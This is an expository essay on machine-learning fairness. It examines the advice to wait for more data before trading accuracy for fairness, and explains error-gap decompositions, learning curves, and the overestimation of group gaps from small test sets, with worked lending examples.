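# Trading accuracy for fairness when data are scarce, and whether group error gaps shrink as data grow

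## The claim that fairness should wait for data

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) considered what to do when a prediction model makes more mistakes for one group of people than for another and there are few data to train it on. Their paper, *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, says that "trading off accuracy for fairness at small sample sizes may be ill-advised". In a model that predicts income, they found that one gap between men's and women's error rates fell by 40% when the training set grew tenfold. Lab Manager's *How to Make AI Less Biased* quotes Irene Chen, the lead author, as saying that computer scientists tend to reach for better algorithms, but "you can often make a bigger difference with better data".

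The argument combines an empirical claim with advice. The claim is that the error gap, the absolute difference between two groups' error rates, shrinks as training data grow. The advice is that developers should not give up accuracy to make a model fairer while data are scarce. Someone could accept the claim and still reject the advice, because a gap that will close in three years does harm until then, and a lender or a hospital could correct its model now and remove the correction later. The experiment varied the size of the training set but did not compare correcting the model early with waiting. The advice is therefore an inference from the finding, and the hedge "may be" is appropriate.

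### Classifiers and their errors

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will not. It learns to do this from a training set, a collection of past cases with known outcomes. Most classifiers compute a score for each case, usually an estimated probability, and predict positive if the score is above a threshold and negative if it is below.

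Developers measure errors on a test set, a group of cases they keep out of training, because a model can fit its training cases far better than other cases, especially when it has few to train on. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, trained several models on the school records of 395 mathematics students. One, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), classified all its training records correctly, but no model was right about more than 66% of the students outside the training set.

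The table shows an invented test of a lender's classifier on 400 applicants, 200 from each of two groups. The lender approves applicants who the classifier predicts will repay. For simplicity, the example assumes the lender also knows whether refused applicants would have repaid, which real lenders don't know.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 108 | 45 |
| Would repay, refused | 12 | 15 |
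| Would default, approved | 16 | 28 |
| Would default, refused | 64 | 112 |
| **False negative rate** | 12 of 120 = 10% | 15 of 60 = 25% |
| **False positive rate** | 16 of 80 = 20% | 28 of 140 = 20% |
| **Overall error rate** | 28 of 200 = 14% | 43 of 200 = 21.5% |
| **Selection rate** | 124 of 200 = 62% | 73 of 200 = 36.5% |

The false negative rate is the share of actual positives that the model misses, here people who would have repaid but were denied a loan. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that the model wrongly flags as positive, here people who would default but got a loan. The selection rate is the share of a group that gets approved, whether or not they would repay.

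Each error rate has its own gap. In the table the gap is 15 percentage points for false negatives, zero for false positives and 7.5 points for errors overall. Chen and colleagues write the gap as Γ = |γ₀ − γ₁|, where γ₀ and γ₁ are the chosen error rate in each group. The choice matters because the group with the higher false negative rate can have the lower false positive rate. Their income experiment used the Adult dataset of 32,561 census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The model missed 44.8% of the women who earned that much and 38.8% of the men. But it wrongly placed 11.1% of the lower-paid men above the line, against 3.3% of the lower-paid women. Which group fares worse therefore depends on whether the harm comes from underestimating income or overestimating it.

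*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) calls Γ the "level of discrimination", and one referee objected to the word in the reviews published by NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper. The referee pointed out that a model predicting who will become a quarterback in the National Football League would make more errors on men than on women, since no woman has ever played in the league. Nobody would call that discrimination. The authors replied that they had in mind uses such as healthcare, employment and criminal justice, where decisions based on unequal errors may be unfair. The referee accepted that such gaps *might* be discriminatory but still wanted a neutral word. "Error gap" is neutral because it names only a quantity, and whether that gap is unjust depends on what people use the model for.

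### Equal errors and equal selection

The two best-known standards of group fairness differ in what they ask to be equal. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed *equalized odds*, under which both the false negative rate and the false positive rate must be the same in every group. Formally, for a prediction Ŷ, a true outcome Y and a group A,

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

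They also defined a weaker version, *equal opportunity*, which requires equal error rates only among people whose true outcome is good (y = 1), such as borrowers who would repay. *Demographic parity*, or statistical parity, requires equal selection rates regardless of the true outcome, Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1). The classifier in the table fails all three criteria. The groups' false negative rates differ by 15 points, which violates equalized odds and equal opportunity, and their selection rates differ by 25.5 points, which violates demographic parity.

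The claim that gaps shrink with data concerns error rates and does not directly address selection rates. Suppose the lender gathers so much data that its classifier becomes perfect. It then approves exactly the people who would repay, 120 in group A and 60 in group B, and every error gap is zero. But the selection rates are now 60% and 30%, and the difference between them has grown from 25.5 points to 30.

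Hardt and colleagues made this a general objection to demographic parity, which rules out even a perfect predictor wherever the true outcome is more common in one group than in the other. They also objected that a lender can satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval percentages match. This can easily happen when the lender has little or no training data on the second group.

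None of this settles which standard is right. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for British civil servants, treats the distribution of error rates and the distribution of outcomes as separate things that a project team may have to justify. A NeurIPS referee asked how the 2018 results would extend to statistical parity. The answer is not obvious, because if the complaint against the lender is that too few people in group B get loans, the first part of the argument gives no reason to expect that more data will help.

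The paper also excludes historical bias in the recorded outcomes from its scope, so its claim applies only where the records are as accurate for one group as for the other.

### Where a fairness intervention can act

A fairness intervention is a change to a model, or to what goes into it, meant to shrink a difference between groups. It can act in three places.

The earliest point at which developers can intervene is the training data. They can give some records more weight than others, or resample them, to weaken the patterns linking group to outcome before training a model. The next is the training objective, the quantity that training minimises, which is normally prediction error. Developers can add a penalty for differences between groups, or train a second model to predict each person's group from the first model's predictions and penalise the first model when the second is correct. The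 last is the decision threshold, where developers leave the finished model unchanged and set a different cut-off for each group. Narla notes that this makes thresholds the practical option for an organisation that buys its model from a vendor and has no access to the training.

Most research has focused on the training objective. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey of 341 publications, counted 212 that changed the training procedure, 123 that changed the data and 56 that adjusted a finished model's output. Some publications fell into more than one category.

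Chen and colleagues contrast data collection with all of these. By data collection they mean both adding records of the same kind (rows in the table) and adding facts about each person (columns). The 40% finding and the sentence about small sample sizes are about rows. Chen and colleagues recommend adding columns when the available facts predict the outcome better for one group than for the other, so that no number of additional rows would close the gap.

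### Why an intervention can cost accuracy

The lender's table can show where the loss of accuracy comes from. Suppose the scores are accurate probabilities of repayment, and a wrong refusal is exactly as bad as a wrong approval. The best rule is then to approve everyone who scores above 50%, because below that an approval is more likely to be a mistake than a refusal is. Suppose the counts in the table come from this rule.

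Now the lender wants equal false negative rates, so it lowers the threshold for group B to 40%. This admits 20 more applicants, of whom 9 would repay and 11 would default. The false negative rate in group B drops from 25% to 10%, the same as group A's. But the change removes 9 errors and adds 11, so total errors rise from 71 to 73. The false positive rate in group B also rises, from 20% to about 28%, and no longer matches group A's.

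The lender could instead raise the threshold for group A until it refuses a quarter of the people in that group who would repay, as in group B. Philosophers call this levelling down, because another eighteen creditworthy people in group A lose their loans and nobody in group B gains one.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, proved the general result for pretrial detention decisions. Let p be the probability that a defendant will commit a violent crime if released, and let c be the harm of detaining one person, measured in crimes prevented. Detaining that defendant has an average net benefit of p − c, which is positive only when p is above c, so the best overall rule is a single threshold at c for everybody. Equalizing detention rates or false positive rates across groups almost always requires different thresholds for different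 groups, and moving any threshold away from c reduces the overall benefit.

They then estimated how much, using records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida. A single threshold that detained 30% of defendants detained 40% of the Black defendants and 18% of the white ones. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of the Black defendants and 14% of the white ones. Equalising those false positive rates while detaining the same number of people raised violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7%. Equalising the detention rates raised it by an estimated 9%.

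Intervening earlier, on the data or the training objective, does not avoid this trade-off. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, showed that for a wide range of fairness measures, the best achievable compromises between a decision maker's goals and group fairness are always group-specific thresholds on the true probability, whichever kind of intervention produces them. The loss of accuracy varies widely in practice. In Narla's tests on law school records, three models cut the difference in selection rates by 96 to 97%, but one lost 15.9 percentage points of accuracy and another lost 1.0. Those figures probably combine two effects, since the adjusted models were also optimized for a slightly different definition of accuracy. When data are scarce, the loss is hard even to estimate. On the German Credit dataset, which has 1,000 records, *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness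 Framework* (2025) found that accuracy tended to fall as the weight on fairness rose, but erratically.

### From shrinking gaps to the advice to wait

The theorems about the accuracy lost to fairness assume that the true probabilities are known, but a model trained on 1,000 examples has only rough estimates of them. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) states that a trade-off is unavoidable when the most accurate model still makes unequal errors and nothing can raise accuracy for the worse-served group. Errors can then be equalized only by making predictions worse for the better-served group. When data are scarce, collecting more can usually raise accuracy for the worse-served group. Chen and colleagues therefore argue that trading accuracy for fairness makes sense only when the model is already close to the best possible and there are no further useful variables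 to measure.

Smith and colleagues offer evidence that accuracy and fairness can improve together outside the datasets researchers usually use. They simulated property tax assessments with 26 million American home sales and found that when extra facts about each property made the assessments more accurate, they nearly always made them fairer too. This supports the general idea only indirectly, because the simulation added facts about each property rather than more properties, and "fairer" meant that owners of cheap homes were less over-assessed relative to owners of expensive ones, not that an error gap between demographic groups shrank.

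The advice also rests on a moral premise, that a less accurate prediction can hurt someone in medicine or criminal justice. Chen and colleagues object in particular to equalising error rates by randomising some predictions, which they consider unjustifiable in clinical tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is. They would rather put more work into collecting data and developing models than accept wrong predictions for the sake of fairness.

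I think the most interesting disagreement is over who pays in the meantime.

 

While the lender waits, the people in group B whom it wrongly refuses bear the harm from its missing data. Hardt and colleagues wanted to shift that burden to the lender. Under equalized odds, a lender can do no better in any group than it does in the group it predicts worst. Poor data on group B therefore reduce its profits on group A as well, which gives it a reason to get better data. On this view, intervening early is one way to get the data. Hardt and colleagues did not test whether firms respond this way, but if they do, people who advise waiting are wrong to assume that the data will come at the same pace whether or not anyone intervenes.

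## Theory of how error gaps change with the amount of data

Whether waiting for more data would help the lender's applicants in group B depends on why the classifier makes more mistakes about them. If it was trained on too few borrowers like them, more data will help. If its learning method suits group A better, or if the answers on the application form reveal little about people in group B, more data of the same kind won't fix those mistakes. Chen and colleagues formalized this distinction by splitting each group's error into noise, model bias and variance.

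### Noise, model bias and variance

Suppose the lender could train many classifiers, each on a different training set of the same size drawn from the same population. Suppose also that 80% of the applicants who give a particular set of answers on the form would repay. The optimal prediction for this profile is "repay", because no rule based only on the form can do better. That prediction is wrong for 20% of these applicants, and this error rate is the noise. The classifiers will not all make the same prediction for the profile, and statisticians call the majority prediction the main prediction. Model bias is the error of the main prediction measured against the optimal one. Variance is how often the individual classifiers' predictions differ from the main prediction.

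When a model predicts a number and its error is the squared distance from the truth, the main prediction is the classifiers' average instead of their vote, and the three parts simply add up. For group a, averaging over everyone in the group,

γₐ = Nₐ + Bₐ + Vₐ

and the error gap is

Γ = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|.

This is Theorem 1 of the 2018 paper. Both γₐ and Γ are averages over possible training sets, so a lender with a single training set can only approximate them, for example by retraining on random resamples of its data.

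Predictions that are either right or wrong need a correction. Their error is the *zero-one loss*, which counts one for a wrong prediction and nothing for a right one. The correction comes from Domingos (2000), in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition for Zero-One and Squared Loss*. For a single profile,

expected error = cₙ × noise + model bias + cᵥ × variance.

Let P be the share of training sets that lead to the optimal prediction. Then cₙ = 2P − 1, and cᵥ is +1 if the main prediction is optimal and −1 otherwise.

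Suppose 70% of the training sets produce a classifier that predicts "repay" for the profile above. The main prediction is optimal, so model bias is 0 and variance is 0.3. The noise is 0.2 and cₙ is 0.4, so the expected error is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.38, or 38%. The noise adds less than 20% because a classifier that predicts default is still right about the people who do default.

Now suppose only 40% of the training sets lead to "repay". The main prediction is then "default", so model bias is 1, variance is 0.4 and both corrections turn negative. The expected error is −0.04 + 1 − 0.4 = 0.56, or 56%. Variance reduces the error here because the classifiers that depart from the majority get the profile right. If a larger training set made them all predict "default", the error would rise to 80%. Lower variance therefore reduces mistakes only where the learning method already tends towards the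 right answer. If the profiles it gets wrong are mostly in one group, that group's error can rise as data grow.

A better choice of definitions would not remove the corrections. Heskes (2025) proved in *Bias-variance decompositions* that zero-one loss, unlike squared error, has no "clean" decomposition, in which noise does not depend on the model, variance does not depend on the true outcomes, and the parts add up to the expected error. In Chen and colleagues' theorem, the noise term for error rates contains cₙ, which changes with the model. Their claim that noise terms cancel when comparing two models, because noise is independent of the model, therefore holds for squared error but not for error rates.

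### What each part responds to

Collecting more examples reduces variance, so it can remove the part of the error gap that variance causes. A group tends to have higher variance when it supplies few examples or when its members differ more from one another in the recorded facts. The problem is worst when the model is flexible enough to fit chance patterns in the sample.

A more flexible model reduces model bias. A straight line can follow a curved relationship well over a short stretch, so if most of group A lies on that stretch and most of group B lies elsewhere, the line fits A well and B badly however many examples it is fitted to. But flexibility usually increases variance, and with 500 records the added variance may raise error more than the reduced bias lowers it.

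A gap in error between groups can remain however flexible the model is. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) derived group errors for a simplified neural network in the limit of many features and many examples. In some of their settings, certain features varied only in the minority's records, and the minority's error then levelled off above the majority's as the model grew.

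Only new variables can reduce noise. Suppose income and past defaults predict repayment well in group A, but people in group B often have irregular earnings that the loan form doesn't record. Group B then has more noise, which a question about irregular earnings could reduce.

Chen and colleagues describe fairness interventions in the same terms. Penalising a model during training or correcting it afterwards in effect adds model bias for one group, and randomising some predictions acts like added variance.

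The lender would benefit from knowing whether noise, model bias or variance contributes most, but it can't measure all three. It can retrain on resampled data to see how much the classifiers disagree. Separating noise from model bias is much harder, because no estimate of noise has a guaranteed rate of convergence without assumptions about the data. For error rates, even whether variance raises or lowers the error depends on the optimal prediction, which is unknown.

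### Why unequal noise rules out a free equality

Proposition 1 of the 2018 paper says that if noise differs between the groups, no model can have an expected gap of zero without additional information or more bias or variance than the optimal classifier. The proof takes two lines. Set the gap to zero and rearrange:

N₁ − N₀ = (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁).

The left side is not zero, so at least one of the four terms on the right is not zero. All four terms are zero for the optimal classifier because it has no bias or variance, so a model with no gap must have some bias or variance.

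With the corrections for zero-one loss, the noise terms depend on the model, but the result still holds. A classifier with no bias and no variance makes the optimal prediction for everyone, so it has the same unequal error rates as the optimal classifier. Any classifier with equal error rates must therefore make a non-optimal prediction for at least one person.

Suppose noise is 10% in group A and 15% in group B, and the lender wants equal overall error rates. No classifier that uses the existing form can be wrong about fewer than 15% of group B, so the lender can equalize the rates only by levelling down, which means raising A's error rate from 10% to at least 15%.

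For false negative rates, "noise" means the share of actual positives that the optimal classifier misses, and a lender can go below that share by approving more people. In the earlier example, lowering group B's threshold led to more defaults but harmed nobody creditworthy in A. The new threshold counts as added bias under the proposition, which therefore shows that equalizing the rates lowers accuracy, but not that doing so harms the better-served group.

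The proposition also does not rule out a zero gap at some training set sizes. With a small training set, extra variance in one group can happen to offset extra noise in the other, which makes the gap zero at that size and at few others.

### Learning curves for two groups

A learning curve gives expected error as a function of the number of training examples. Chen and colleagues assume that above some minimum size each group's curve follows an inverse power law,

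γₐ(nₐ) = αₐ nₐ^(−βₐ) + δₐ.

Here nₐ is the number of training examples from group a. The floor δₐ is the error from noise and model bias that remains with unlimited data. The first term is the error that more data can remove. Its size depends on αₐ, and the exponent βₐ sets how fast it falls. Halving this error takes four times the data when βₐ is ½ and sixteen times when it is ¼.

If the groups keep fixed shares s₀ and s₁ of a growing training set of n examples, the gap is

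Γ(n) = |α₀(s₀n)^(−β₀) − α₁(s₁n)^(−β₁) + δ₀ − δ₁|.

The power terms vanish as n grows, so the limiting gap is |δ₀ − δ₁|. Under this model, more data always lower both groups' errors, but the gap between them need not fall steadily. An appendix to the 2018 paper shows that two such curves can cross as many as twice. Its example is 100/x² + 1 and 50/x, which meet near x = 2.1 and again near x = 47.9. The gap between them falls to zero, rises to 5.25 at x = 4, falls back to zero and then rises towards 1. If the exponents are equal, the curves cross at most once.

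### Three gap curves from one formula

Let each group's error be a floor plus 2/√nₐ, with 90% of the examples from the majority and 10% from the minority. At 1,000 examples the majority has 900 and a removable error of 2/30, or 0.067. The minority has 100 and a removable error of 2/10, or 0.2. For a training set of any size, the difference in removable error is

2/√(0.1n) − 2/√(0.9n) ≈ 4.216/√n.

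The table shows the error gap when the floors are equal, when the minority's floor is 0.05 higher, and when the majority's floor is 0.05 higher.

| Training examples | Equal floors | Minority's floor higher | Majority's floor higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.133 | 0.183 | 0.083 |
| 7,111 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.000 |
| 10,000 | 0.042 | 0.092 | 0.008 |
| 100,000 | 0.013 | 0.063 | 0.037 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004 | 0.054 | 0.046 |
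| No limit | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

If both groups have the same error floor, waiting for more data looks like good advice, at least for people who can wait, because the gap shrinks toward zero with no loss of accuracy. If the minority's floor is higher, increasing the data from 1,000 to 10,000 examples halves the gap, but the next 90,000 examples reduce it by less than 0.03, and no amount of data brings it below 0.05.

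In the last column, the gap is 91% smaller at 10,000 examples than at 1,000, a larger drop than in either of the other columns. But it reaches zero near 7,100 examples and then grows again, with the majority worse off. A developer who stopped measuring at 10,000 examples would miss this reversal and conclude that more data had solved the problem. A correction that favoured the minority at 1,000 examples would widen the gap at 10,000 if nobody removed it.

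The gap depends on each group's share of the data as well as on the total. Suppose the lender with 1,000 examples and equal floors can collect 800 more. If it collects them in the same proportions as before, the gap falls from 0.133 to 0.099. If it collects all 800 from the minority, each group has 900 examples and the gap is zero. The lender could also reach zero by deleting 800 of the majority's examples, but this would triple the majority's removable error without reducing the minority's. A zero gap alone is therefore poor evidence that a data policy is good.

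### Differences and ratios can disagree

The claim that gaps shrink with data refers to the difference between the two error rates. Their ratio can grow even as the difference shrinks, as in the middle case from the table if the majority's error floor is zero and the minority's is 0.05.

| Training examples | Majority's error | Minority's error | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.7% | 25.0% | 18.3 points | 3.8 |
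| 10,000 | 2.1% | 11.3% | 9.2 points | 5.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.7% | 7.0% | 6.3 points | 10.5 |

More data reduces the error rate for both groups, and by more percentage points for the minority. But the minority's error rate is about four times the majority's at 1,000 examples and more than ten times at 100,000. The ratio rises because the majority's error approaches zero while the minority's does not. If the errors instead approached 10% for the majority and 15% for the minority, the differences between the groups would be the same, but the ratio would fall from 2.1 at 1,000 examples to 1.8 at 10,000 and eventually to 1.5.

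Ratios also depend on whether one compares error rates or accuracies. In the table, the minority's accuracy is 80% of the majority's at 1,000 examples and 91% at 10,000, which looks like progress towards equality. The difference between the groups' rates is the same size for either measure, and it can be read as a number of people: it falls from 183 extra errors per 1,000 members of the minority to 92. Someone asking whether the remaining errors are fairly distributed may still care more that a growing proportion of them fall on the minority.

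### What one group learns from the other's data

The worked example assumes that the majority's records teach the model nothing about the minority. That is usually too pessimistic, because a missed payment may well mean much the same thing in both groups. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, added a term for what a group gains from the whole dataset:

error of group g ≈ σ_g² n_g^(−p) + τ_g² n^(−q) + δ_g.

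Here n_g is the number of examples from group g, and n is the total number across all groups. The coefficient σ_g² measures how much of the removable error depends on the group's own data, τ_g² measures how much depends on the total, and δ_g is again the error floor. If the lender trains a separate model for each group, τ_g is zero and the formula reduces to the earlier power law. If group membership is irrelevant to the prediction and the model reflects that, σ_g is zero and the removable error depends only on n.

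Rolf and colleagues derive an intermediate case in which the outcome depends on d facts in the same way for both groups, but each group has its own baseline. With noise σ², the expected squared error for group g is approximately

σ²(1 + 1/n_g + d/n).

The model learns each group's baseline from that group's own examples, which produces the 1/n_g term. It learns the effects of the d facts from everyone's examples, which produces the d/n term. The d/n term is the same for both groups, so it cancels out of the gap. With ten facts, 900 majority examples and 100 minority examples, the gap is about 0.009σ². Two separate models would each have to learn all eleven numbers (one baseline and ten effects) from their own group's data, and the gap would be roughly ten times as large.

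Pooling the data can also worsen results or widen the gap between groups. Rolf and colleagues found that, in one case, dropping one source of skin images improved results on the others, although the formula implies that an extra example from any source never hurts. Subramonian and colleagues compared the gap under one shared model with the gap between separately trained models, in simulations where the groups were equally large but their features had different effects on the outcome. When features outnumbered examples and the model was large, sharing a model tended to increase the gap.

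They found the opposite with images of handwritten digits, which they coloured red or green at random. They corrupted 5% of the red digits' training labels and 25% of the green ones'. Networks trained on each colour separately had very different error rates, but a single network trained on both did about equally well on each. The cleaner red examples helped it classify green digits. Whether the majority's data help the minority therefore depends on how similar the two prediction problems are and how large the model is relative to the data.

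The scaling formula also implies that a developer who cares only about overall accuracy should often oversample the minority. If γ_g is group g's share of the population and both groups have the same exponent p, the share of the training set that minimises overall error is proportional to (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)). In the worked example with equal floors, a minority that makes up 10% of the population should supply 19% of the training set. With 1,000 examples, this lowers the removable part of overall error slightly, from 8.0% to 7.8%, because the hundredth minority example reduces overall error more than the nine-hundredth majority example does. The gap between the groups falls much more, from 13.3 to 7.6 percentage points. The lender needs no extra data and gives up no overall accuracy, although the majority's own error rises by about a third of a percentage point.

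### What the power law assumes

Using a power law with a positive exponent means assuming that error falls with every addition of data, that each addition helps less than the last, and that the new examples come from the same population as the old ones. Using a single exponent for two groups, as in the worked example, adds the assumption that error falls at the same rate for both. When Rolf and colleagues fitted their formula to real datasets, they found it more realistic to let the exponents differ by group.

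*LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) tested the first two assumptions on 72 curated datasets with a wide range of learning methods. About 14% of the learning curves departed significantly from steady improvement with diminishing returns. In about 7%, the error rose and had not recovered by the largest training size. The typical error in fitting a power law was more than ten times as large for curves that rose somewhere as for those that only fell.

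The departures occurred mainly with certain methods. They affected 38% of the curves for linear discriminant analysis, an older statistical classifier, and 28% for a basic neural network, though rescaling the input variables fixed most of the neural network's curves. The rates for the methods in the 2018 income experiment were 1.5% for decision trees, 3.0% for random forests and 5.3% for logistic regression, about what false alarms alone could produce in tests at the 5% significance level. Chen and colleagues therefore had good reason to expect smooth curves from their models, but there is less reason to expect them from other methods.

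These curves measure error in the whole population, however, and a smooth overall curve can hide rising error in a small group. If error rises by five points for a minority of 10% and falls by one point for everyone else, overall error still falls by 0.4 points.

Theory also predicts gaps that rise before they fall. Subramonian and colleagues analysed a simplified neural network with more features than training examples, and found that the gap peaked when the number of adjustable parameters equalled the number of examples. A model of that size can only just fit every training example exactly, and small changes in the sample can change its predictions a lot. They found the peak by enlarging the model, but their formulas depend on the ratio of parameters to examples, so the gap for a model of fixed size should show a similar peak as the number of training examples grows past the number of parameters.

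A good fit is weak evidence of what causes a curve's shape. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, analysed a learner that masters situations one at a time as it meets them. If all situations are equally common, error falls exponentially. If a few are common and many are rare, error follows a power law, because the learner waits longer and longer to meet something new. Other mechanisms produce the same shape, so Novikov concludes that we cannot tell how a learner works from the shape alone.

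Novikov's model leaves out generalisation from one situation to another, which accounts for most of what a modern classifier does, so it is more useful as a warning than as a description. But it offers one possible reason why exponents might differ between groups. A group whose members' circumstances vary more has a longer tail of rare cases, so its error will fall more slowly as data grow.

### Why the limiting gap is hard to estimate

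The case for waiting for more data depends heavily on the limiting gap, which nobody can observe. Developers estimate it by fitting error curves to the dataset sizes they have and reading off the floors. At practical sizes, removable error usually makes up most of the curve, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, so the data provide little information about the floor. They illustrated the problem with simulated data whose true noise they knew, training models on 32 to 131,072 examples and extrapolating from several sizes in that range. Even then, they could not recover the floors with high accuracy. The limiting gap is even harder to estimate because it is the difference between two floors, and errors in either estimate affect it.

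Their headline figure, a 40% fall in the gap for ten times the data, is consistent with both a permanent gap and one that eventually disappears. If both groups' removable errors fall in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, a 40% fall between 1,000 and 10,000 examples implies that the gap levels off at about 41% of its size at 1,000. But if both groups have the same error floor and their removable errors fall more slowly, with an exponent of 0.22, the same 40% fall implies that the gap eventually disappears. At 100,000 examples, the predicted gaps are 47% and 36% of the gap at 1,000, a difference that a modest test set could easily miss. Fitting a curve to many data sizes constrains the answer better than two points do, but it still requires distinguishing a floor from a slow decline.

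Rolf and colleagues had this problem with the same census records. When their random forest could use variables that revealed a person's sex, the fitted floor for women's error was 0.055. When they removed those variables, it dropped to practically zero while the men's floor stayed at 0.16, so the implied limiting gap rose from about 0.105 to 0.16. Removing information cannot reduce noise, so the drop probably reflects the fitting procedure more than a real change in the women's floor. In the second fit, the term for women's own data had an exponent of 0.018, which means that halving it would take about 50 quadrillion times as much data. The term is therefore nearly constant for any dataset that could exist, and it acts as a floor that the fitting procedure put in a different part of the formula.

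Rolf and colleagues caution against reading such parameters literally. They advise anyone interpreting them to check how the estimates change with the choice of subsets and to compare the power law with alternatives such as an exponential curve.

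## What small samples do to measured gaps and to fairness constraints

Developers have to estimate today's error gap from a test set because they cannot observe it, just as they cannot observe the limiting gap. Any fairness intervention acts on that estimate. When the test set contains few people from one group, the estimate tends to be too large, and a correction based on it can be badly wrong.

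### Why measured gaps tend to be too large

Suppose the lender's classifier approves 80% of the people who would repay in each group, so there is no real gap. This share is the true positive rate, which is 100% minus the false negative rate. The lender tests the classifier on 50 people who would repay from each group, and by chance it approves 42 in group A and 38 in group B. Another test might give 38 and 42. The error gap is an absolute difference, so it is 8 points in both tests and does not average out to zero as the signed differences would.

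If a group's true positive rate is p and the test set contains n of its true positives, the measured rate has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The standard error of the difference between the groups, which is the typical size of the chance error, is therefore

√(0.16/50 + 0.16/50) = 0.08.

The absolute value of a normally distributed error with mean zero averages √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard error, so the expected measured gap is about 6.4 percentage points. With 5,000 true positives in each group, it is 0.64 points.

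The table gives the average measured gap, in percentage points, for three pairs of true positive rates.

| True positive rates | Real gap | 50 positives per group | 500 per group | 5,000 per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 80% | 0 | 6.4 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 80% and 75% | 5 | 7.8 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| 80% and 60% | 20 | 20.1 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

The bias is serious only when the real gap is small compared with the standard error. But it can imitate the very effect that Chen and colleagues reported. In the middle row, a test set ten times as large cuts the average measured gap by 35%, although the classifier and the real gap stay the same. An experiment that enlarged its test set along with its training set would find shrinking gaps even if extra training data did nothing. (Variance in training also produces gaps, but those are real.)

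Keeping the test set the same size prevents this mistake, but it doesn't remove the bias. With 50 positives per group, a real gap that fell from 5 points to zero would appear to fall only from 7.8 to 6.4.

### Correcting the estimate

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that the problem extends to most ways of summarising differences among many groups. They examined six summaries, including the difference between the best-served and worst-served group and the variance of performance across groups. For those based on absolute deviations, the proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of an absolute value is at least the absolute value of the average. For the variance they derived the exact bias:

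expected measured variance = true variance + average of σₖ²,

where σₖ is the standard error of the measured performance in group k. They then divided 5,000 simulated people into between 5 and 150 groups, and all six summaries came out too high. The excess grew with the number of groups, because each group then had fewer members. A model can therefore look more unfair by language than by age simply because there are more languages.

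The formula also gives a correction, which is to subtract the average squared standard error and treat a negative result as zero. For two groups, this means subtracting σ_A² + σ_B² from the squared gap. In the lender's test with 50 positives per group, that sum is 0.0064. A measured gap of 10 points has a square of 0.01, so the corrected square is 0.01 − 0.0064 = 0.0036 and the corrected gap is 6 points. A measured gap of less than 8 points is corrected to zero.

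Analysts often put an interval around the estimate with the bootstrap, repeatedly redrawing people from the test set with replacement and recomputing the estimate each time. Redrawing adds further chance variation, so Lum and colleagues subtract roughly twice the single correction from each recomputed variance. In 1,000 trials with 100 simulated groups whose true performance was identical, the 95% intervals with no correction or a single correction never contained the true variance of zero. The doubly corrected intervals contained it more than 99% of the time.

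They then applied the method to a classifier they trained on the Adult census records, which were also used in the 2018 income experiment. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in true positive rates among five racial groups and among eight age groups. The doubly corrected intervals included zero in both cases. Some of the groups were tiny. The group that the dataset labels American Indians and Eskimos made up 0.9% of the test set, or about 130 people, and only those who earned more than $50,000 count towards its true positive rate.

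A test on so few people could easily miss a large gap, so an interval that includes zero is not evidence of equality. The result is also weak evidence against the finding of Chen and colleagues, who compared men with women and had thousands of records for each group. But it does show that a developer could have given up accuracy to remove racial differences that the data could not establish.

### How many people it takes to detect a gap

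Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of people an auditor needs. To detect a gap of size τ between two groups, the minimum is

n = [(z₁ + z₂)(σ_A + σ_B)/τ]².

The values z₁ and z₂ set the risks of a false alarm and of a missed gap. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection, they sum to 2.80. σ describes the variability that one person contributes, before dividing by the sample size. For true positive or false negative rates, σ² is p(1 − p)/π, where p is the group's rate and π is the share of its members whose true label is positive.

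In the lender's original table, the false negative rates were 10% in group A and 25% in group B, and 60% of A and 30% of B would repay. This gives σ_A = 0.39 and σ_B = 0.79. Detecting a 15-point gap therefore takes

n = (2.80 × 1.18/0.15)² ≈ 484 applicants.

The most efficient way to divide the sample is in proportion to each group's σ (Neyman allocation), which here means testing about 159 people from A and 325 from B. The lender tested 200 from each, which gives it only a 67% chance of detecting a real gap of 15 points. It did find a statistically significant gap, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 27 points.

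If group B made up 10% of applicants and the auditor sampled applicants without regard to group, the requirement would rise to about 2,240. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so with the same variability, a 5-point gap would take nearly 4,400 people even under the best allocation. As a gap shrinks, it therefore becomes harder for a developer to tell whether it has closed.

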